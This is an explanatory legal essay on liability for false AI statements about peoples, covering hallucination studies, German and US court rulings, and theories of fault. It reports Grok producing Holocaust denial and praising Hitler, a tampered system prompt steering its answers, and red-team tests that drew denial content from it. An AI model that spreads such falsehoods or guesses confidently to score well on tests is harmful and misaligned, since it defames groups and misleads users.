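# Legal accountability for what AI systems say about groups and peoples

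## What is at issue when an AI system is wrong about a people?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok sometimes make false statements. If a false statement about a named person damages their reputation, that person can sue for defamation. In July 2026, for example, Judge Meghan Adams let an American activist proceed with a claim in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* over a criminal record that Google's AI had allegedly invented for him.

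A people is in a weaker legal position than an individual. Suppose a chatbot tells its users that an ethnic group carried out a massacre that never took place. The accusation is worse than most that individuals sue over and affects far more people, yet in many countries none of them may have a claim because the text names nobody. Adams lists among the elements of defamation in Delaware that the statement "refers to the plaintiff", which one member of a group of several million will struggle to show. Other branches of law might fill the gap, depending on the country and the kind of falsehood.

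### How the same falsehood reaches many users

Developers train a language model, the program behind a chatbot, on an enormous body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. To answer a question, the model uses these estimates to pick a word (or a fragment of one), adds it to the text so far and repeats the process. Nothing in this process checks whether the sentence is true. An output is the text that an AI system produces in reply to a user or posts publicly. Many chatbots also search the web and write from the pages they find. This helps, but the text can still contain claims that appear on none of those pages, as Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*

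A model's predictions tend to be accurate on subjects that come up often in its training data, but on rarer ones it relies on association. Henderson and colleagues report that an early version of ChatGPT generated a false claim that a court had found Mark Lemley, one of the paper's coauthors, liable for misappropriating trade secrets, apparently because he writes academic articles about trade secrets. The false sentences also read exactly like the true ones, and some include invented quotations from reputable newspapers.

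Some errors have a statistical cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares writing true sentences with the simpler task of sorting sentences into valid and invalid. It proves that a model fresh from its first stage of training will make errors in writing at least roughly twice as often as it would in sorting. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them, so it sorts sentences about them badly and must also make errors when writing them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces the problem but does not remove it, partly because most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

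The date of a treaty between two small countries, like a person's birthday, is hard for a language model to infer from other facts. A model may be even more likely to make errors about a massacre that survivors recorded in two alphabets, with three spellings of the village's name. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites research in which false continuations became more probable than true ones when the correct facts were rare or inconsistently expressed.

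Some errors repeat and others don't. The program picks among likely words with some randomness, so its wrong answers can vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, they got three different wrong dates. A lawyer would have trouble calling that a statement of anything. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) separated random errors from persistent ones by putting the same multiple-choice question to a model in several equivalent forms, such as with the options shuffled. They counted an answer as persistent if two randomly chosen forms produced it at least 80% of the time. Models had similarly poor accuracy on two benchmarks but made very different kinds of errors. On a medical test, the errors were largely random, and the answers to more than half the questions changed with the form of the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a test built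 around popular misconceptions, the models mostly repeated the same wrong answers.

Ganesh and colleagues trace persistent errors to misconceptions and myths in the training data, among other sources. An old slander against a people is one such myth, and it may exist in thousands of copies. Here, "systematic error" means a false or skewed statement that a model produces repeatedly across users, wordings or languages, as distinct from a single slip.

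Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models that can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.61 to 0.74 on hard four-option science questions, and from 0.30 to 0.49 on mathematics problems without options.

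Switching chatbots does not necessarily help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the equivalent figure averaged 87%. For almost every legal question in that study, at least one of the fifteen models was right. Yet a majority vote among them got only 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

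These figures need some discounting, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers and models will sometimes pick the same one by chance. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested free text and found that fifty answers from one model to the same request were usually nearly identical in meaning, but the requests were for things like a metaphor about time, which can't be true or false. None of these experiments was about peoples. They make it plausible that thousands of users could receive the same false accusation in separate conversations, but they don't show how often this happens.

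### Private answers and public posts

Most AI outputs are read only by the user who asked for them. When ChatGPT falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, the only reader was a journalist who, according to the ABA Journal, had already seen warnings that the information might be wrong. Grok, by contrast, has an account on X, where anyone can read its replies and pass them on. Browning (2026) recounts the long apology that xAI issued in July 2025 after Grok made antisemitic statements and praised Hitler. Grok has since posted a denial about Auschwitz.

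Whether a statement is public or private matters because many speech laws depend on an audience. Defamation generally requires at least one reader other than the claimant, and criminal laws on hatred or denial commonly require a public statement. A post on X meets both conditions. A private answer meets the first but may well fail the second. A further problem is that the user might have coaxed the model into giving that answer.

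Systematic error makes the line between private and public statements look rather artificial. A model that gives the same false answer to a hundred thousand people has an audience as large as a newspaper's, even though each conversation is private. Proving that many people received the same answer is hard because the provider (the company that offers an AI system to users, whether or not it trained the underlying model) holds the records. The claimant in the Delaware case put his audience at 2,843,917 users, a number he got from the chatbot. Adams accepted it only as a possibility to test later with evidence. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, fall somewhere in between because each answers one person's search but appears on a page that looks like a reference source. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026),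 the claimant in that case lists several people who he alleges saw the same or similar falsehoods.

### Three test outputs

The AI errors that trouble peoples differ in kind, and a law that covers one kind may not cover another. The sections below therefore apply each body of law to the same three invented examples of AI output, all of which are false.

- Output A denies a documented genocide: "What happened in Rwanda in 1994 was a civil war with losses on both sides, and nobody planned to destroy the Tutsi."
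- Output B falsely accuses a living ethnic group: "The Tarevi murdered four hundred villagers at Sarn Bridge in 1993 and have covered it up ever since." (There are no Tarevi. A real name here would only add to the problem.)
- Output C is a repeated but non-insulting error about a nation's history or borders: "Tarevia was a province of its northern neighbour until 1991." In the example, Tarevia has been independent since 1920.

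We assume each comes in answer to an ordinary question from a user who was not trying to elicit it. A and B could be private answers or public posts, and either might do harm even if it appears only once. If C appears only once, it is a slip of the kind found in any encyclopaedia. It becomes interesting only if a model keeps giving it to schoolchildren, journalists and officials in several languages.

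### What a legal claim needs

A legal claim over a false statement usually needs five things, though the details vary by country and type of law. All five become more complicated when an AI system made the statement or when the injured party is a group.

1. A statement of fact. Google has argued, as Mealey's (2026) reports, that its disclaimers keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as conveying facts, and statements about a nation's past have the added difficulty that they shade into interpretation.
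2. Someone to whom the law can attribute it. Attribution is the legal step of treating an output as the statement of a person or company that can be held responsible. The candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), include the system's owner, its developer and whoever deploys it, and where the error is a widespread prejudice, each of them can point to the countless people who wrote it down first.
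3. A legally recognised victim. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes defamation as the remedy for harm to the reputation of a "living or juristic person" (the second meaning a company or similar body), and a people is neither.
4. The required fault. Where a public figure sues a company in the United States, Adams notes, the guilty state of mind has to belong to the individuals responsible for the publication, which is awkward when no employee wrote or read the sentence. A named person can at least create knowledge by sending a complaint, whereas it is unclear whose letter would count as notice from a people.
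5. A remedy that a court can order. A Munich court has issued a temporary injunction telling Google to stop spreading certain false claims in AI Overviews, as Security Management reports, but an order protecting a people would have to cover every wording of the falsehood without also driving the model to refuse honest questions about that people's history, and damages would have no obvious recipient.

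Claims over the three outputs would face different obstacles on this list. A is plainly false, but the dead cannot sue and the text names no survivor. B comes closest to ordinary defamation and would be an easy case if "the Tarevi" were one man. It is hard to say that C has harmed anyone's reputation, so a claim would need a law that protects either accuracy for its own sake or the standing of the nation.

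Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general legal principles, developed case by case, can handle AI and that new statutes would mostly do harm. He may be right about attribution and fault, since judges have long had to decide who is responsible for a company's products and what its staff knew. The missing victim is a different problem. It would also arise if a newspaper printed output B, so it does not come from the technology, and waiting for courts to develop the law may not solve it.

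### Civil, criminal and regulatory liability

The missing victim matters most in civil liability, where the injured party sues, usually for money or for an order to stop. In criminal liability, the state prosecutes and a court can punish without a victim coming forward. But prosecutors must normally prove a guilty state of mind, which Henderson and colleagues consider "nearly impossible at the scale of modern systems" when the accused is a model's developer. They add that some of the hateful text that safety testers draw out of models may not be unlawful in the United States.

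Regulatory liability means that a public agency enforces companies' statutory duties through orders and fines. The agency may not need an injured claimant or proof of intent, and the fines can be large. The Federalist Society's *When AI Defames* cites a maximum of £18 million or 10% of qualifying global turnover, whichever is greater, which is the limit in Britain's Online Safety Act. But an agency can enforce only the duties set by statute, and some of those also apply only where an individual is involved. The same article describes a 2024 complaint to the Austrian data protection authority over false ChatGPT outputs. The complaint relied on a duty to keep personal data accurate, which does not cover a people's history.

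Several families of law might apply to outputs A, B and C: group defamation, vilification laws, denial laws, national-honour laws, consumer protection and advertising law, and the rules on AI systems, online platforms and defective products. Some of these families involve more than one of the three kinds of liability.

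## How often do AI systems err about groups, and is the error systematic?

In early 2026, testers at jugendschutz.net, Germany's joint federal and state centre for protecting minors online, asked Grok for a picture of a classroom with a message on the board saying that Auschwitz was a lie, and Grok produced it. They also asked for twenty social media posts that question the Holocaust. Grok compiled twenty from X, with links and engagement figures, and the only historical context it gave was half a sentence about "a range of denial rhetoric". In August 2025, Grok had refused the same request and briefly explained why such posts are harmful. The centre's report, *Grok* (2026), concludes that xAI had apparently loosened the rules since then.

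However, the testers asked for the denial they got, and the report doesn't give the number of attempts. Their tests show that a safeguard was missing, but not how often a pupil who asks an honest question about the Holocaust gets a denial, which is the figure that matters for outputs A, B and C.

For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. They wrote two short accounts of each, one following mainstream scholarship and the other following a documented distortion by a government or movement. Five mid-sized models then wrote about every event in eleven formats, such as a plain answer or a museum label, and three other models judged whether each text was closer to the scholarly account. The share of texts judged not to be closer to it ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B.

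Outright denial was rare. The judges gave their worst score, for presenting the distorted account as the truth, to between 0.8% and 4.2% of the failing texts. This was about one in a thousand of all texts for GPT-4.1-mini and one in 75 for Mistral-7B. The models far more often softened the event, left out its worst facts or gave the two accounts equal standing. Output A shows some of this in the phrase "losses on both sides", though it ends in outright denial. A law that covered only outright denial would miss most of these errors.

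More capable chatbots do better, though the evidence for this is thinner. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, asked six chatbots, in three languages, seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine, such as whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed the propaganda, but in 5–19% of cases they treated documented facts as matters of perspective. DeepSeek used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers (29%). Samokhodskyi describes DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers as entirely accurate, while Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, describes them as mostly accurate.

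Earlier chatbots seem to have been much worse. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) analyses 666 answers that ChatGPT and the forerunners of Gemini and Copilot gave in September 2023 about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. At best, about half agreed with the historians' account. The chatbots handled general questions about the Holocaust better than questions about lesser-known killings, such as the Lviv pogrom of 1941. UNESCO's 2024 report on AI and the Holocaust warned that ChatGPT had invented a campaign of mass drownings. These tests used different questions from the newer ones, so the figures don't measure progress exactly.

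### Countries, borders and the language of the question

Factual errors like output C are more common about some countries than others. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, of which GPT-4.1 did best, on 23,446 questions drawn from reports of notable events since 2015. Of 22 countries, twelve scored at least 20 percentage points below the United States. The widest gap, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, was 41 points, and excluding events too recent for some models' training data narrowed it by only one point. Accuracy rose with a country's GDP (a rank correlation of 0.73) but had little to do with its population. The test counted refusals as wrong answers, so these gaps reflect failures to answer as well as false answers. *ListQA* (2026) also reports the weakest results for Africa and Asia in every family of models, although 78% of its questions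 concern North America.

Language may add to the problem. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) suggests that models recall a country's facts better in that country's own language. When Almeida and colleagues tested local languages for 16 countries, they found little difference for ten of them, but accuracy fell sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. An Ethiopian who asks about Ethiopia in Amharic is therefore disadvantaged by both the subject and the language.

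On disputed matters, the language of the question can change which side's account a user gets. In *Same question, different history* (June 2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked eleven models in twelve languages who had invented or discovered 21 disputed things, and analysed 75,896 answers. Alexander Popov appeared in 85% of the Russian answers about radio and about half of those in other languages, while Guglielmo Marconi appeared in nearly all of them in every language. Asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of the model naming that claimant by 80% (95% confidence interval 33% to 143%). But an answer can leave out a claimant without stating anything false, and only 4.6% of answers presented one inventor as settled fact with no rival.

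Models' answers vary more on territorial disputes. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, collected 3,117 answers from nine models on 24 political issues. On seven disputes between countries with different languages, the stance reversed in 36.7% of cases when the language changed. On the Aegean islands dispute, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. However, many of the prompts were about which side was "justified", and a court could hardly call either answer false.

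Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in Chinese and English. He reports that 15 models were inconsistent between the languages, but his table shows a difference for only 12. He found one of these differences statistically significant, that of DeepSeek Chat, which passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English and none the other way round. But his test suits larger samples, and an exact test on these four questions gives a p-value of 0.125, so even this result could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 scored full marks in both languages.

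### Religious and ethnic groups

None of these studies counted invented accusations against real peoples, so nobody can estimate the rate of output B from them. Research on religious and ethnic groups has mostly measured stereotypes.

For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion, and left the others open. The researchers looked for other traits that turned up at least twice as often as usual, correcting for the large number of comparisons. They then asked 247 people in Britain which of these associations were harmful. Every model produced at least 20 harmful associations. In 12 of the 23 models, Jewish characters were disproportionately likely to work in finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared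 in at least half the models, and more capable models did no better. Most of the researchers work for Giskard AI, which sells AI testing, but they have released their data and code.

No single story in that collection is false, and a novelist may write about a Jewish banker. The skew is a good example of systematic error because it becomes visible only across thousands of stories. For the same reason, it is a poor fit for laws that apply only to a specific statement.

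Older models stereotyped groups more overtly. In 2021 Abid and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" and got violent continuations about 66% of the time, according to Mohammad and Sheikh in *MIRAGE* (2026). In a separate set of tests, GPT-3 likened Muslims to terrorists 23% of the time. Le Jeune and colleagues note that modern models rarely produce anything so overt when researchers score one output at a time. The association has survived, however. In the debate-style tests of *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), models assigned more than 80% of terrorism stereotypes to Arabs in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language, where an even split would have given 20%. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) compared gender, race and religion across six systems and four languages, and religion had the highest bias score every time. The paper cautions that this ranking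 depends on the pairs it compared, which for religion meant only Christians and Muslims.

### Training data, instructions and users

Legal fault may depend on the cause of an error. Most of the errors so far probably come from training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links a model's factual recall to its size and to how often a topic comes up, so models are likely to recall less about peoples with few books about them. No employee decided that a model should know less about Congo than about Canada, so a claimant would have to argue that the provider knew or should have known of the pattern and did too little about it.

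The two Grok incidents of 2025 had a different cause. On 14 May, Grok began to answer unrelated posts on X, including one about baseball, with remarks about the baseless claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before every conversation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In the same week, Grok's replies cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. A post from Grok's account on X attributed this to a programming error of 14 May, but a chatbot's explanation of its own workings is no more reliable than its other outputs.

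On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology four days later, xAI blamed an update to the code around the model, not the model itself. The company said that for sixteen hours, outdated instructions had pushed Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The headline of Stanford CIS's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* suggests that the instructions also encouraged bluntness. A claimant in a case like this has much more evidence, because people wrote the instructions and the company could date the change to the hour.

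When Ortu and colleagues explicitly requested the distorted account, for instance in a post defending a country against "false accusations", the share of failing texts rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. A provider can fairly argue that the user is the author of such a text, but that argument is weaker if the provider's product used to refuse the same request, as Grok did in 2025.

Experiments can partly separate these causes. Guey and colleagues sent bare questions through an interface for developers, without adding instructions, so the differences they found probably come from training. If an error appears in the consumer app but not in a test like theirs, suspicion falls on the provider's instructions, its search tool or its filters. (Samokhodskyi filmed the Russian chatbot Alice replacing a truthful answer about Bucha with a refusal.)

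Fault may also depend on whether the provider had a way to reduce the errors. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), models were less accurate on claims from the Global South, but their accuracy exceeded 98% when they were given the right document. It dropped when they had to find the evidence on Wikipedia. Le Jeune and colleagues reduced harmful associations with an instruction that forbade stereotypes, but an instruction to make characters diverse and inclusive had no such effect.

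### Proving that an error is systematic

A screenshot of one output proves only that a model can produce it. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models on 14 statements in four languages, requiring a yes or no answer to each. Across four identical runs, the models gave the same answer every time in only 75–81% of cases, depending on the language.

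Suppose that an expert for the Tarevi writes 50 neutral questions about Sarn Bridge, varying the wording and the language, and asks each one 20 times in fresh conversations. Of the 1,000 answers, 30 accuse the Tarevi of the massacre. The error rate is 3%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000) = 0.03 ± 0.011,

or about 1.9% to 4.1%. If users asked a million such questions, one would expect somewhere between 19,000 and 41,000 false accusations. The two doubtful answers out of seven that Samokhodskyi got from DeepSeek are a much higher rate, but by a method suited to small samples they are compatible with anything from 8% to 64%.

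The formula assumes that the 1,000 answers are independent. If all 30 accusations came from two of the 50 questions, the expert has found two bad questions, and the true uncertainty is much greater. A provider would also ask who marked the answers. If the marker wrongly flags 1% of the accurate answers, about ten of the 30 accusations would be false positives. Almeida and colleagues used a model as their judge, and it disagreed with a human on 11.5% of a sample of 200 answers. When accusations are this rare, people should read every answer that the software flags. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), US federal judges have weighed a technique's known error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, so the expert should report the marker's error rate as well as the model's.

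To test whether the model treats the Tarevi differently from others, the expert could ask the same questions about a neighbouring people that is equally innocent. If the model accuses the neighbours in 10 of 1,000 answers, the difference is two percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 3.2, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If it accuses them in 24, the interval runs from −0.8 to 2.0, and the provider can argue that the model falsely accuses all groups at about the same rate, which would weaken a claim of bias even though the accusation would still be false.

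Guey and colleagues offer a good model for such evidence. They fixed 1,380 questions in advance, sent each one to every model five times and alternated the order of the names. Two models from different developers marked the answers and agreed on 98.4% of decisions about who had been named. They also included magnetic resonance imaging as a control. Its rival claimants are all associated with English, so any apparent effect of language there would have to be noise.

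It is unclear whether a 3% error rate counts as systematic. It falls far short of the 80% that Ganesh and colleagues required of a persistent answer. But thirty answers that all tell the same false story about the same bridge don't look like random slips, whereas thirty answers describing different massacres would. A sensible threshold would probably depend on the harm, since a 3% error rate is tolerable for the height of a bridge but much less so for an accusation of mass murder.

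### Who writes the answer key?

All these rates depend on someone's judgment of which answers are correct. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and under his rules an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass. An answer failed if it used a phrase such as "One China principle", apparently even if it was only reporting Beijing's position. Makhortykh and colleagues combined the work of Western and Ukrainian experts and left out arguments they considered ideological. A Russian defendant would certainly challenge that selection. Cocu and colleagues consulted a professional medievalist, but their statements include the claim that the Treaty of Trianon was an injustice to Hungarians, which historical records cannot settle.

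Even with an agreed answer key, graders reach different results. In Ortu and colleagues' study, which involved no historians, GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate was 8% when one model did the judging and 28% when another did.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) took its answers from the public database Wikidata, which places Loaita Cay in Vietnam although China and the Philippines also claim it. The paper could resolve the problem by dropping the question, but a court can avoid the question only by dismissing the legal claim.

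Before the test, evaluators can separate questions that an institution has already answered from those on which historians really disagree. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda treated the genocide of the Tutsi as beyond reasonable dispute, so output A is false by a standard that the claimant didn't invent. Samokhodskyi similarly relies on the European Court of Human Rights and UN investigations. Where historians really disagree, an accurate answer reports the disagreement, and it is an error to present one side as settled.

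Someone still has to decide which disagreements are real, since deniers also claim to be one side of a debate. Output C can be checked against the recorded date of a declaration of independence, but the northern neighbour may teach its children that the state founded in 1920 was never lawful. Experts from both sides could try to agree on an answer key before anyone runs the test. If competent historians on both sides cannot agree on the answer to an item, a court should be slow to call either answer false.

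## Who answers in law for what a model says?

Even if everyone agrees that an output is false, a claimant still has to show who is legally responsible for it. A language model is not a legal person and owns nothing, so the claim has to be against someone else, and a provider may argue that the user who typed the question is the real author. Named people and organisations brought the leading cases on attribution. The Tarevi would also have to show who is responsible before it mattered whether a people can sue.

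### German courts and the provider's own words

In August 2025, Grok answered a German user on X with a list of institutions that supposedly depended on public money. Grok included Campact, a campaigning association, and claimed that a high share of its income came from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, and on 23 September the Hamburg Regional Court (*Landgericht*, or LG) ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. In barely a page of reasoning, LG Hamburg (2025) found that xAI operates the Grok account and had at least adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there. It made no difference that an AI had written them. The judges thought that, if anything, users would give Grok's posts extra weight because Grok describes its statements as based on facts.

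Since the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true, but xAI submitted nothing. The order is weak authority because only one side argued the point and the court issued it as an interim measure, without a hearing. Reports of a Hamburg ruling on Grok in March 2026, including the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, describe the same facts, so they probably concern this order and not a later judgment.

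The Munich Regional Court gave much fuller reasons on 28 May 2026. The case, LG München I (2026), began with a Google search for a publishing house and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview opened with "Yes", associated the publisher with dubious practices and subscription traps, and advised readers what to do about them. The overview had confused the publisher with other companies, and the first source it listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

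The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement. A search engine normally points to other people's pages, but this overview answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges also reasoned that if Google were not liable, nobody would be, because the publisher could not sue the websites, which had never connected it with the scams. Vetrugno writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was not.

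The injunction bars Google from repeating eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. By the time of the ruling, Google's overviews had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out the old text coming back.

The publisher lost on two points, one of which is relevant to output C. The overview had also claimed that the publisher worked with a particular debt-collection firm. The court did not think this claim damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, so the publisher had to show that it was false, and did not. A nation that complains of a wrong but non-insulting date would probably also have to prove that the date is wrong. Output B accuses people of murder, so a German court that accepted the claimant's right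 to sue would probably expect the provider to prove that the massacre happened.

The ruling may not last. Xpert.Digital quotes a statement, apparently from Google, saying that the company disagrees and plans to appeal. Four days after the ruling, another German court described the same product differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, recommended cheap imitations of its brands. The Berlin judges found that an ordinary user sees such texts as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. They also found that Google does not steer what the texts contain.

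*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the two rulings are compatible. The Berlin court was applying trademark law, which asks whether a company uses a brand in its own advertising. The perfume texts also largely kept to what the search results contained, whereas the overview in the Munich case went beyond them. This explains the different results, but the courts also disagree about facts, such as how much control Google has over the text. If a higher court agrees with the Berlin court about control, the Munich court's reasoning will be weaker.

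The difference matters for slanders against peoples. Under either approach, an accusation that a model has made up is the provider's own statement, or nearly so. But if forty nationalist websites already accuse the Tarevi and the overview fairly summarises them, the provider can cite Berlin. The Munich reasoning would count against the provider, because it treated Google as having adopted customers' complaints by rewording them, and did not accept anonymous reviews as proof that the complaints were true.

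Two other German rulings from 2026 went against the companies. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the Aachen Regional Court issued an injunction against Google after its AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Google had declined to act when the doctor complained. A company that puts a chatbot on its website can also be responsible for what it says, even if the company bought the technology elsewhere. Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI* that in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a cosmetic surgery clinic liable because its chatbot gave two doctors specialist titles they did not hold. That judgment was not yet final in June.

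### Safe harbours

Providers would prefer to be treated as hosts or search engines. Safe harbour rules shield online services from liability for content supplied by others. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for what its users store until it learns that the material is illegal and fails to act promptly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires search engines to act only once someone alerts them to a violation that is obvious at first glance.

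The Munich court refused Google both forms of protection. A search engine cannot check millions of strangers' pages, and the internet would be hard to use without search engines. But Google can check an AI Overview, at least by comparing it with the pages it links to, and people can search well without one. The judges left open whether Google's duty to check begins only with a complaint, since the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form. But they declined to limit the duty to obvious violations. That decision would help the Tarevi a good deal, because hardly anyone at Google could tell at first glance who did what at Sarn Bridge in 1993.

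When a chatbot answers from its training alone, users have no linked pages to check the answer against. This weakens the argument that checking is easy, but it also leaves the provider with no third-party content to cite in its defence. As the Munich judges pointed out, the Digital Services Act still allows courts to order even a host within the safe harbour to end an infringement.

The American safe harbour is wider. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied this even when the service knew about a falsehood and left it up. If Section 230 covered AI outputs, most of the fault questions below would not arise.

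Whether it does depends on the word "another". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A model composes its sentences, so its provider seems at least partly responsible for creating them, as Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. The counterargument is that a model only recombines what other people wrote, at a user's request. Courts usually ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. An invented massacre would easily meet that test, while an exact quotation from a web page probably would not. Paraphrases of popular myths, which account for many systematic errors about peoples, are harder to judge.

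The two best-known American rulings on AI defamation do not resolve whether Section 230 protects companies from liability for what their models say. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google sought dismissal on publication, actual malice and damages, but not on Section 230. It accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. Companies with good lawyers do not usually leave a complete defence unused, so OpenAI and Google may doubt that Section 230 would work here, or may want to avoid a precedent that it doesn't.

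### Disclaimers and readers

ChatGPT made its false accusation against Mark Walters while summarising a lawsuit for a journalist. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist of possible errors and the journalist soon established that the story was false. Google's lawyers in Delaware drew a two-part test from the ruling, and Walters failed both parts: whether a reasonable reader in that setting would have taken the text as fact, and whether the actual reader believed it.

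Adams, the Delaware judge, was unwilling to apply this reasoning at the start of a case. Delaware law does not require that anyone believed the statement. Google had not put its warnings in evidence, so she could not tell what they contained or who had seen them. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and Walters had not rebutted expert testimony about the warnings in that case. At this early stage, Robby Starbuck, the activist suing Google, needed only to show that he could possibly win.

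German judges have given disclaimers less weight. Google argued in Munich that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful because readers could disprove it with further research. It compared the overview to a front-page headline, which many people read without turning to the article. The court also said the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Part of this reasoning was specific to the case, since the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A prominent warning beside a particular claim might have changed the result.

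The German view seems better for systematic errors. A general notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" doesn't identify which sentence is wrong, and a newspaper could not escape liability by printing the same notice under its masthead. The Georgia approach is also based on one reader who happened to have the lawsuit in front of him, whereas a pupil asking about Sarn Bridge has nothing to check the answer against. If thousands of people receive output B, some will believe it despite the notice.

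### Four theories of fault

Even when a court attributes an output to a company, it might not order the company to pay damages. The form of liability in the Munich case is a kind of strict liability, meaning it does not depend on fault, but it leads only to an injunction ordering the company to stop. For damages, the German Civil Code generally requires intent or negligence.

In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled out strict liability for most defamation claims involving matters of public concern in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). A private person must prove at least negligence, and a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

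#### Negligence in design

The first theory is that a careful company would have built a more accurate system. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, is well placed to test this theory. It sued Google in 2025 over AI search results that wrongly described it as being sued by the state's attorney general, and it says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private figure, it can win by proving negligence, and unlike Walters, it can point to lost business.

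*Walters* shows how hard this proof may be. The plaintiff argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system that it knew would sometimes make things up. The Georgia court replied that on this view no amount of care would be enough, which would amount to strict liability. A claimant therefore has to identify a precaution that the company failed to take. Possible precautions against errors about peoples include giving the model reliable documents on the events it gets wrong. It would help to show that a competitor had taken the same precaution at a reasonable cost.

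#### Failure to act after notice

Once someone has complained to the company, a court can avoid much of the difficulty of deciding what a model "knew". Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that a company may not know in advance what its model will write about a given person, but its employees do know after a specific complaint. If the complaint shows that a quotation is invented or that a source does not exist, and the company lets the model keep repeating the story, a court can find that the staff who read the complaint had the necessary knowledge.

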